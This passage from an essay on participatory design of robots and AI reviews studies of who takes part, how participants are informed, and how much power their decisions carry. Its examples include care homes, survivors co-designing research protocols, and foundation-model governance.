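4. Their decisions bind whoever builds and runs the robot.

Suppose a care home votes on whether its robot should knock before entering, and all four premises hold. A resident who wanted it to knock and lost the vote can think the home treated her fairly and still think the rule is a bad one. Legitimate decisions can be mistaken, and a majority can keep outvoting the same few people.

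The premises hold to different degrees, and the fourth makes the first more demanding. Leaving people with dementia off a residents' panel deprives the home of information if the panel only gives advice, but it gives some residents power over others if the panel makes the final decision.

### Who gets invited

Researchers usually decide who takes part. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 papers on AI projects that used participatory methods, some involving robots, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. In 74 of the projects, the leaders chose the participants themselves. Only six built a relationship with a community and used it to help decide who should take part.

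In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) looked at recruitment in 37 projects and interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on people they already knew. Finding new partners is slow, and one interviewee's colleague had emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a successful collaboration. But another interviewee warned that researchers who rely on existing contacts are "just talking to the same people with the same interests".

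Bystanders are especially easy to miss. Cooper, Horne and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Review and Thematic Analysis of Community-Collaborative Approaches to Computing Research*, examined 47 papers in which researchers developed technology with a community. Nearly all the projects included people who would use or maintain the result, but only nine included anyone who would not. One of the nine, a project to design a canoe for paddlers with visual impairments, also involved members of the general public. Including people who won't use the technology is even more important when designing delivery robots.

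Two-thirds of the projects that Cooper and colleagues reviewed found participants through an existing community organisation. This is sensible because such organisations often have their members' trust and some staff time to spare, but it also makes their leaders gatekeepers. A disability charity that welcomes delivery robots because many of its members need cheap deliveries might not think to suggest a wheelchair user who wants the robots off the pavement. Researchers can reduce this risk by asking the organisation for people who disagree with it, recruiting a few participants by another route, and reporting disagreements instead of presenting a consensus.

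Some projects use stand-ins for the people affected. Delgado and colleagues found projects in which teachers stood in for children, and actors played patients for the designers of a health-counselling chatbot. In Poprcova, Lefter and colleagues' *Value Elicitation for a Socially Assistive Robot Addressing Social Anxiety* (2025), eight participants, mainly academics who work on mental health technology, spent about 70 minutes discussing a robot for people with social anxiety. They worked from a story about Tim, a fictional PhD student who struggles with presentations and small talk. One group rated shame as a risk of low importance. We don't know whether people with social anxiety would agree, because the workshop did not recruit them.

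Starting with experts may have made sense here, because a group workshop could be very stressful for people with social anxiety. Written answers or private interviews would have been gentler ways to include them.

Delgado and colleagues also count statistical models, like those that voted on behalf of the food charity's stakeholders, as stand-ins. Such a model records what someone thought at one moment. An interviewee who had built such a system found that many people's priorities had changed by the end of the exercise, and compared modelling those priorities to "trying to hit a moving target".

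No project can include everyone. Kim and colleagues interviewed a researcher who had left out a group because the extra approvals could have added years to the study. The researcher later thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than none. That is right if the aim is to find problems, because one wheelchair user can show a team that its robot blocks a ramp, but such a sample is poor evidence that wheelchair users have agreed to the robot.

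### Understanding the choices

Several of the researchers Delgado and colleagues interviewed doubted that participants understood the technology well enough to discuss it. Projects often respond by putting a specialist in user research between the participants and the engineers. The specialist can translate in both directions, but also decides what to pass on. One interviewee, who worked on the algorithms, "hardly got to talk to" the participants.

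In *Community Futures With Morally Capable Robotic Technology*, Mott and Williams propose teaching communities enough to judge robots for themselves. They imagine teachers, administrators and parents choosing a classroom robot that can respond when a child breaks a moral norm. The group has to make most of its decisions before anyone has spent time with the robot.

A school must first judge a company's advertising claims, which might include that its robot always knows when someone is being rude or can read children's feelings from their faces. Mott and Williams considered both tasks very hard to do reliably, so a well-informed administrator would ask for evidence. The school then needs a policy on what the robot should handle. For example, it might let the robot remind two quarrelling pupils of the steps for resolving a conflict, but have a teacher handle a racist remark. Finally, parents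 may have to decide whether their child can be alone with the robot.

For the content of this teaching, Mott and Williams turn to Project 2061, a science education programme that the American Association for the Advancement of Science began after Halley's Comet passed in 1985 and named after the year of its return. They select seven of its guidelines:

- Designers should consider who will make, sell, run, maintain and dispose of a device, and what that will cost.
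- A technology's value can differ between groups and change over time.
- Complex systems have layers of control, and even automatic ones need human control at some point.
- Risk analysis can make side effects less likely, but psychology also affects how the public sees risk.
- Adding components, and links between them, gives a system more ways to fail.
- Social and economic forces strongly influence which technologies people develop and use.
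- Anyone deciding on a technology should ask about the alternatives, the costs and risks, and who benefits or suffers.

None of these guidelines requires programming, and a school that took the last one seriously would ask most of what it needs to know. But they are broad, so a parent could accept all seven and still be unable to tell whether a particular robot reads faces well. Mott and Williams offer them as a starting point and did not test them with a community.

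There is some evidence that teaching helps participants influence a design. In *Towards Considerate Embodied AI* (2026), people without technical training designed healthcare robots for several facilities, moving from storyboards to cardboard models and then full-size prototypes. Teaching sessions along the way helped them progress from free brainstorming to reasoning about what engineers could build. This should make their requests easier to act on, but it could also make those requests less ambitious if participants learn to treat an engineer's habits or a company's budget as fixed limits.

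Engineers have gaps in their understanding too. *Exploring cultural imaginaries of robots with children with brittle bone disease* (Stimson, 2024) describes an earlier case study in which robot engineers treated healthcare workers' jobs as a list of tasks and missed the emotional work and quick decisions involved. They also assumed that staff who resisted robots didn't understand them. A team that starts from that assumption will use its teaching sessions to promote robots.

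In her own ongoing study, Stimson brings together robotics researchers, children with brittle bone disease and their families to write short science fiction stories about robots. The idea is that everyone already knows how to talk about a story, so nobody has to learn the other side's jargon. The participants also handle real robots at each workshop.

### Letting participants set the terms

Taking part can be harmful. In *Ethical Considerations When Constructing Participatory Design Protocols for Social Robots*, Zytko and Louie (2022) identify three dangers. Participants may suffer physical or emotional harm. Researchers may exploit them, since the work advances a researcher's career but may bring participants little. And the activities may be so tightly structured that participants cannot contribute in the way they want. All three dangers were pressing for Zytko and Louie, who were planning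 robots to help prevent sexual violence. Survivors know much that such a project needs, but explaining it could force them to relive what happened.

Zytko and Louie then worked with Datey, Soper and colleagues on *Ethical Participatory Design of Social Robots Through Co-Construction of Participatory Design Protocols*, which describes how 19 people planned the design process before anyone designed a robot. The participants included women and LGBTQ+ people, who face a higher risk of sexual violence, as well as researchers and a nurse who examines victims of assault. Four survivors chose to meet the researchers together, at a secluded restaurant table, so they could support each other. The other 15 joined private video calls.

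In the first round, 15 people each worked on whichever part of the process mattered most to them. The researchers sorted their ideas into five topics: recruitment and incentives, comfort, design activities, prototypes, and testing. In the second round, 12 people, eight of them from the first round, chose among the ideas to produce a single plan.

| Part of the process | What the participants decided |
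|---|---|
| Who designs the robot | Mainly people who are at risk of sexual violence or have experienced it; heterosexual men may take part in separate sessions |
| Pay | $20 to $40 an hour, with food and professional recognition |
| Therapy | Available for as long as the robot is in development |
| Company | A choice of online or in person, alone or in a group, knowing who else will be there; no newcomers in an established group |
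| Questions | A "safety button" for skipping any question |
| Consent | A form that gives best and worst cases, trigger warnings and ways to stop |
| Length | Groups of no more than four or five for up to two hours; individual sessions of up to an hour |
| Testing | A choice of watching actors use the robot, trying it or taking it home |

Some of these demands draw on knowledge that a research team might well lack. The participants rejected the offer of a single free therapy session because losing access to care could leave someone worse off. They wanted a button because saying aloud that a question is upsetting can also be upsetting.

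The process for settling the final plan was less satisfactory. The first people to book a session in the second round made their choices, the next could confirm or change them, and so on until the last person settled the plan. If one participant limited groups to four, the next raised the limit to five, and the last put it back to four, only the last choice would count. The survivors who had met together went first, so anyone after them could overrule them.

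Datey and colleagues acknowledge that this gave the last participants disproportionate power. They used the method because people in the earlier sessions had recommended it, so that later participants could see the earlier preferences when making decisions. That recommendation counts in the method's favour because it came from the people with the most to lose, but those people agreed to the method without knowing which of their choices others would reverse. The researchers could have kept the benefit and removed most of the unfairness by sending the finished plan back to everyone and discussing any objections.

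The study also shows how hard it is to avoid steering people. The researchers deliberately set no limits in the first round, but some participants found this overwhelming and asked for limits. The researchers then placed the robot in a private bedroom where two people were about to have sex, a choice they described as arbitrary. This ruled out other settings, such as a bar or a student party. The five topics also didn't include whether anyone should build such a robot.

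The introductory slides, meant to inform participants, were at first so detailed that a few people openly doubted whether they were qualified to help. The researchers simplified the slides, played down their own expertise and pointed out knowledge that each participant had and they lacked. Anyone who teaches communities about robots, as Mott and Williams propose, could run into the same problem.

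Researchers still set the terms on which participants plan the work. Adding another layer of planning would not solve this, because researchers would set the terms for that layer too. Letting participants revise the plan as the work goes on is more useful. Datey and colleagues recommend this because people could not say much about how to test a robot that nobody had yet designed. Their study produced a plan but no robot, so it can't show whether the therapy or the button would protect anyone.

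Even so, they gave participants an unusual amount of control. None of the 80 projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed had brought people in early to deliberate about the process or their own role in it.

### What participants get to decide

The fourth premise is the one that current practice fails most clearly. Delgado and colleagues recorded what participants in the 80 projects could influence:

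| What participants could do | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Help shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Have a say in the model, such as which features it uses | 8 |
| Stay involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero is partly a result of how they chose the papers. They looked for projects that designed an AI system, and a project might never have led to such a paper if its participants had refused the system. The other low figures are harder to attribute to this selection.

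Most of the researchers interviewed wanted to give participants more power but felt unable to. In companies, senior management set the targets. In universities, funding ran out, and projects had to fit a term or produce a quick publication. One interviewee in industry admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was better than nothing.

A two-hour workshop can be better than nothing, for instance if someone points out that a robot's voice is too quiet. Delgado and colleagues argue that it can also be worse than nothing. It may take more from people than it gives them, or reinforce the power of those who already dominate a community. It may also prevent something better, as when a manager tells residents who want a vote on the robot that they have already had a workshop.

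*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a newer survey, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects and classed 39 as community-led, the largest of the main groups. Participants helped define the problem in 85 projects and were involved in governance in 72. The survey included only projects that had documented a way for participants to influence decisions, so its seemingly more encouraging results can't show that practice has improved since the earlier review. Mushkani presents them as a description of the collection, not the whole field.

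Even in this favourable sample, participants were involved in training a model in only 16 projects and in developing a model in only nine. This may matter less than it seems, because deciding what a robot is for is a bigger decision than adjusting its model. It is more worrying that Mushkani classed only three projects as co-governance.

Stimson says few participatory robotics projects get beyond early prototypes or guidelines. She bases this on a review that was still in preparation, but her claim fits the projects with older adults, none of which put a robot designed by its participants into continuing daily use. Karaosman's systematic review, *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (2026), also found that current projects don't include stakeholders enough in design and implementation.

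When a project does produce a working robot, the researchers tend to make the final decisions. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (2026) describes Blossom, a robot that guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. After hearing from students and therapists, the team reduced a swivelling movement that people found distracting and made the robot respond to touch. Some participants also wanted to use the system on their phones. The team did not build a phone version because it needed steady webcam recordings for the study, which phones could not reliably provide. This was reasonable for a study, but it put the researchers' need for data ahead of the participants' convenience.

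*Interprofessional and Agile Development of Mobirobot* (2026) is about a therapy robot for children. The paper uses a scale of involvement whose top level includes the power to end the project. The patients, who tried out prototypes, were at a middle level.

A decision can also bind people who arrive after it. In *ESSbots* (2026), a board of teenagers helped design a group of small robots over a series of workshops, and its members said they liked the robots more because the team had used their suggestions. Teenagers who joined for a later workshop thought they might have liked the design better if they had been there earlier. A care home would face this problem constantly, since new residents inherit the rules that earlier residents chose.

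### Participation-washing and unpaid work

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn that AI developers could repeat the participation-washing already common in other fields. They point to cities that require a public workshop before approving a building project. The experts hold the workshop to get the permit, and may then ignore what people told them.

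Companies have commercial reasons to listen to people, and these can be useful. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten, and found that commercial priorities were the main reason for involving stakeholders. A company that sells robots wants to know if customers can't hear them. It has less reason to ask whether a customer's cleaner objects to the robot's camera, because the cleaner isn't buying anything and a robot without a camera might sell worse.

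An outsider can detect participation-washing by asking what changed because people took part, and what would have happened if they had said no. Projects often don't publish enough to answer these questions. Mushkani proposes that each project record, at minimum, who took part, at what stage, which decisions they influenced, and how their input became a decision. The last item is the most revealing, because a project couldn't satisfy it by reporting that it held four workshops. It would have to report something like a vote by the residents' panel that led the supplier to change the default.

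Sloane and colleagues also argue that AI already depends on the work of people who don't know they are participating. Photographers took the millions of pictures in ImageNet, a dataset that helped launch modern image recognition, and low-paid online workers labelled them. Web users label images when they prove to a website that they are human. *Power to the People?* (2022) objects to calling this participation, because people can participate only if they know they are doing it.

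Robots could extend this kind of work into homes and hospitals. A nurse who corrects a delivery robot ten times a shift may be improving a product that its maker will sell to other hospitals. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and pay those who contribute. But payment would not give the nurse any influence, because the company could still decide by itself what the robot learns from her corrections.

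### Robots that run on someone else's model

Suppose a care home meets all four premises as far as it can. Its residents write the robot's rules, and the home promises to follow them. If the robot runs on a general-purpose AI model, the residents still can't control what the model learned or when its developer replaces it.

Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how far communities can directly shape a foundation model. One reason is that the companies that own the models have little incentive to share control, because doing so would expose them to criticism and perhaps regulation. The other is that a model meant for everyone has no particular setting, so participants have to judge values in the abstract. A teacher may have no useful opinion on whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying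 clear intentions", but could say a lot about a tutoring program in her own classroom.

If a public body owned the model, only the first of these obstacles would disappear, because the second comes from trying to build one model for everyone.

Suresh and colleagues suggest adding a layer, called the "subfloor", between the general model and each local use. It would serve one field, such as medicine, and organisations from that field would run it. In one example, hospitals want software that writes up conversations between doctors and patients. Patient groups could pool recordings of different accents and dialects, use them to improve a shared speech model, and check it for known biases. Each hospital's patients and staff would then decide whether to use it. In another example, a journalists' union could license its members' work to AI companies collectively, since a single writer has too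 little leverage to demand payment.

Both examples are hypothetical, though Suresh and colleagues discussed them with people who work in those fields. The approach seems promising for robots. One care home can't make a model's developer do anything, but an association that buys robots for a thousand homes could demand notice before the model changes and run the residents' test cases on the new version. The first premise would still be a problem for the association, because somebody would have to choose who speaks for the residents of all those homes. An adapted model also inherits faults from the general model it's built on, so the association might find a bias that it couldn't remove.

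### Making decisions bind

The most direct way to give participants real influence is a contract. A care home could agree with its robot's supplier that the robot will not message relatives without the resident's permission, that the supplier will give 60 days' notice of a new model, and that the residents' panel can suspend any function. The panel would need the right to enforce these terms itself. Otherwise the home's manager could waive them in return for a discount.

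Some earlier cases suggest that formal rights make a difference. The union in Örebro got little from its seats on management's committees, but management accepted that the planning system had to stop until the two sides agreed on it. Under California's law on police equipment, police cannot use a robot until elected officials approve it. Neither case was a controlled test, and in both the people with the new power were already organised or in office. A residents' panel with the same formal rights might be too dependent on the staff to use them.

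Paying participants would help with this, and with recruitment. Kim and colleagues' interviewees stressed that community organisations need money for staff and coordination as well as for the people who attend. Without pay, most participants will be people who can afford to give up an afternoon. But a panel that depends on the supplier for its income may hesitate to stop the supplier's robot. It would be safer if the supplier paid the money at the start into a fund it could not withdraw from, including enough for a technical adviser whom the panel chooses.

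Decisions also need someone to carry them out after the researchers leave. Three of the five researchers Kim and colleagues interviewed said the tools they had handed over to non-profits were no longer in use. Sometimes the researchers had moved to another university, and sometimes the organisation had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm useless. One interviewee said "there's not a ton of funding available for maintenance of systems".

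Long partnerships seem to help, though the evidence comes from a handful of interviews. In one case, a non-profit never adopted the algorithm for daily use but still benefited from the research, partly because a senior researcher had known someone in its field for years. Such relationships take time to build. One team that Cooper and colleagues describe spent 18 months setting up a community advisory board.

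Continuing control can become a burden. An interviewee told Delgado and colleagues that full participation would mean people coming to the office to make every decision, until "they don't have a life to live". This is an exaggeration, but care home residents probably don't want a weekly meeting about a robot. They could leave routine changes to the staff and keep a veto over a short list of decisions, such as what the robot records, whom it tells and when it may enter a room. The residents should vote on the list again every year, so that people who have moved in since the last vote get a say.
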